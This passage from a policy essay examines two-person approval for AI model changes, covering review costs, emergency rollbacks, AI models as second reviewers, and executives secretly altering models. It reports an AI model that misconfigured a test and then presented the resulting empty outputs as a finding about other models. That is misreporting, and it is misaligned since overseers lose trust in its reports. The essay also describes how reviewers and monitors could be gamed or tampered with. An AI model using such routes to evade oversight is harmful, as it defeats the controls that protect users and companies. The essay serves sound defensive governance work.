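*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* takes a narrower position. It asks companies to tell regulators about multi-party authorization for "sensitive operations", but leaves them to decide which operations are sensitive. The case for limiting approval in this way is that employees have what Anderson calls a "compliance budget", meaning that they will put only so much time and effort into security procedures that get in their way. If they use it up on approvals for spelling corrections, they will have less left for checkpoint swaps. Controls also tend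 to stay in place after the reason for them has gone. As of 2020, the big accounting firms were still telling clients to make staff change their passwords every month, years after NIST had withdrawn that advice.

Other proposals focus on who has access, regardless of seniority. Anthropic has recommended that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes access tiers for the most advanced internal models, based on what each person needs and possibly on security clearance. A chief executive rarely needs to edit a prompt or open a file of weights, so denying that access would have almost no effect on the company's work. Executives may also have the most to gain from a model that secretly favors them. Anderson observes that all the famous financial frauds of $100 million or more involved senior insiders,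 either as perpetrators or as negligent managers.

A company could combine all three by requiring a coworker's approval for access to any production system, giving executives no exemption, and reserving full content review for the changes marked for two people in the table. The weakness of the narrower position is that someone has to classify each change. Software can do most of the classifying by treating every change as serious unless it fits a short list of exceptions.

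### What review costs

Reviewing 200 prompt edits a month at 20 minutes each takes a team about 67 hours, or two-fifths of one engineer's working time. If 80 of the edits are spelling corrections that software can clear, reviewing the other 120 takes 40 hours.

At an assumed $150 an hour, each 20-minute review costs $50. Let *p* be the share of edits that would do harm, *c* the share of those that the approver stops, and *H* the average cost of a harmful edit. Review pays for itself if

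*p* × *c* × *H* > $50.

If one edit in 1,000 is harmful and the approver stops half of those, the average harmful edit has to cost more than $100,000 for the second approval to be worth its cost. A company could easily lose that much from one bad edit to a product with millions of users, but probably not from one to a small internal tool. The formula works better for mistakes than for sabotage, because a company can estimate how often its engineers make mistakes but doesn't know how many of them would sabotage a model, and more might try if nobody checked.

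Changes can spend more time waiting for review than being reviewed. If each of the 120 edits waits four hours, the total delay is 480 hours. Engineers can do other work in the meantime, but an urgent correction still reaches users four hours late. Assigning one approver to be on duty each day would shorten the wait without rushing the review.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

The 20-minute estimate assumes that approvers will still spend 20 minutes on each edit as the number of edits grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

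Output per developer approached the target after ten months. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

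The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total had also tripled, so the number of these changes grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment doubled. A reviewer who left no comment may still have read the change carefully, but the pattern suggests that people had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

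This did not obviously reduce quality. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps much of the earlier review had achieved little. But a company reverses a change only after someone notices a fault, so the figures are weak evidence about harm that takes months to appear. He et al. also caution that their measures miss incidents and lasting problems with the code.

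They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review and set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage. A developer could apply this advice to model changes by limiting how many each approver handles in a day. Once an approver reached the limit, further requests would wait or go to someone else.

### Emergencies

Faults also appear at night, when no approver may be available. Rolling back immediately and reviewing the decision later is clearly better than waiting. If a bad update gives harmful advice in one of every 200 conversations, an assistant with a million conversations a day gives it about 208 times an hour, so waiting three hours for someone to wake up would add about 625 cases. If the engineer on duty rolls back immediately and turns out to be mistaken, users lose the latest improvements until morning.

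The same argument doesn't justify letting one person make a new repair. A line that an engineer adds to the prompt at 3 a.m. is a change that nobody has reviewed or tested, so it should go through the emergency override, with its alerts and expiry. OpenAI's quick prompt edit was sensible when GPT-4o became sycophantic, because the rollback took about a day. A company that can restore an old version in minutes has less need for such edits.

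A dishonest engineer could fake an emergency to bring back an old weakness. To prevent this, the system should let a person acting alone restore only recent versions that the company hasn't withdrawn. The next day's reviewer should check whether the emergency was real and whether the rollback removed any safeguard.

Banks have long accepted something similar. When cash machines fail at a weekend, the engineer on call may log in and fix the live system from home, and auditors examine the record afterwards. Anderson adds that older banking systems ran on an IBM operating system that let administrators do anything except find out which of their activities the auditor was monitoring. An AI developer could copy that feature, since engineers can't easily evade a review when they don't know what the reviewer will look at.

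### Can an AI model be the second person?

An AI reviewer could ease both problems, since it is available at 3 a.m. and can read 200 edits without tiring. It may also review changes better than a person. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of scholarly articles with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure King and Worthington could construct.

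A good reviewer can still be a poor second reviewer if it misses the same problems as the first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. So replacing one of two human reviewers with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticisms, but using two AIs reduced it considerably. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so the AI reviewers also found problems that people had missed.

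Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes research by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. They didn't mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ones. The human reviewers could have been wrong too, and the comparison didn't count problems that only the models noticed. Still, this was a small benefit from eight reviewers, and a company would need to keep AI reviewers from seeing each other's conclusions.

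The risk is greater when an AI agent writes a change and a copy of the same model approves it. If a flaw in training led the agent to write a bad instruction, the copy may judge it to be good. The copy may also favor work written by its own model. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

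The size of the bias is uncertain. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models score stories and found that they favored their own family only slightly. But judging stories is quite different from judging a safety change, and a model can share its copies' blind spots even if it doesn't favor those copies. Garg also raises this concern and suggests that a monitor built on the same base model as the system it watches might inherit that system's dispositions and values.

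Approving a model change also takes more judgment than finding errors in it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. An earlier test, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), found that the best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An approver who made that mistake with a safety test could block a good checkpoint, or approve a bad one because an empty answer contains nothing harmful.

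Models are improving fast, so these weaknesses may shrink. Accountability will probably remain a problem for longer. King and Worthington list unclear responsibility for errors among the worries about AI reviewers. A human approver can lose a job, face questions in court or tell a journalist what happened. An employee risks being reported each time they ask a person to be an accomplice, but can try hundreds of wordings on a private copy of an AI reviewer until one passes. An insider with access to training might even tamper with the reviewer.

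An AI model can therefore replace the second person for spelling corrections and similar low-risk edits, where a program would do nearly as well. For the changes in the table that need two people, an AI should be an additional reviewer, preferably built on a different model from the one that wrote the change. The human approver should form a view before reading the AI's. The company should also plant known bad changes to measure what share the AI reviewer flags and how often it raises false alarms. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks for both figures for AI monitors.

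### When the chief executive wants the change

A two-person rule helps a chief executive control the staff, but it constrains the chief executive much less. A chief executive can replace an approver who says no, just as a president can dismiss an official for refusing an order. One who also owns the company doesn't even have to persuade a board.

A company's owner can legitimately and openly decide that its assistant should be blunter or avoid a subject. An approver can ask for tests and point out problems, but shouldn't have a permanent veto over the product. A secret change, however, deceives users and often the company's own staff, so a rule that makes changes hard to hide can be useful even if it can't stop a determined owner.

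If executives have no direct access to prompts or weights, an executive who wants to give a model a secret loyalty needs at least one person to request the change and another to approve it. Either might refuse, resign or talk. The approval record would also contain their names, which gives them a reason to think about how the change would look to an investigator. The executive could order staff to suspend the rule, but more people would then know that something unusual was happening.

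AI agents could remove this protection. If an agent can prepare a poisoned fine-tune and an AI reviewer counts as the second person, one executive could alter a model without any other human knowing. This is a stronger reason for requiring a human approver than the errors AI reviewers make, and it would become more important as models improve.

Companies have a partial answer to dishonest executives. Anderson explains that, in theory, internal controls let the chief executive keep track of the staff, and outside auditors let the shareholders keep track of the chief executive. A board committee led by an outside director appoints the auditors, but Anderson asks who appoints the outside directors. In his experience, they tend to be friendly with the chief executive. Accounting firms have also offered cheap audits to win clients and made their money from consulting, which gave them a reason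 not to offend the managers.

OpenAI gave its board a role of this kind in late 2023. The board could reverse a decision by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his team to release a new model, The Edge Singapore reported. That power covered releases but not later edits to a model already in use. Its strength was also doubtful, because the board had dismissed Altman that November and he was back within five days.

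Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated board to oversee how a company uses its most advanced models internally, with a separate team to enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. They also propose that companies share information about those models' capabilities and safeguards with government agencies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that companies describe their defenses against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since a public description would help a malicious employee. The annex would include the approximate number of people with each type of access. These disclosures don't give anyone outside the company a veto, and they are useful only if the regulator can judge what it receives.

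An outside approver with a real veto would help most if the chief executive could not dismiss that person or decide whether to renew their contract. But outsiders would struggle to review 200 prompt edits a month, and a company would be reluctant to show them every unreleased model. They would also see only what the company's staff chose to provide, unless they could run their own tests. Outsiders are not always skeptical, either. When the *Financial Times* questioned Wirecard's accounts in 2019, the German financial regulator began a criminal investigation of the journalists.

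An outside approver should probably have to consent to changes in the approval rules, but not to routine model changes. The company could give the outsider one of the keys needed to change the rules, and automatically send that person the hash of every model it puts into service, with the names of those who approved it. A chief executive who wanted to suspend the two-person rule would then need the outsider's consent, or would have to run the model on machines that bypassed the system. The outsider could detect that bypass only by checking the machines, so the contract should allow inspections without notice.
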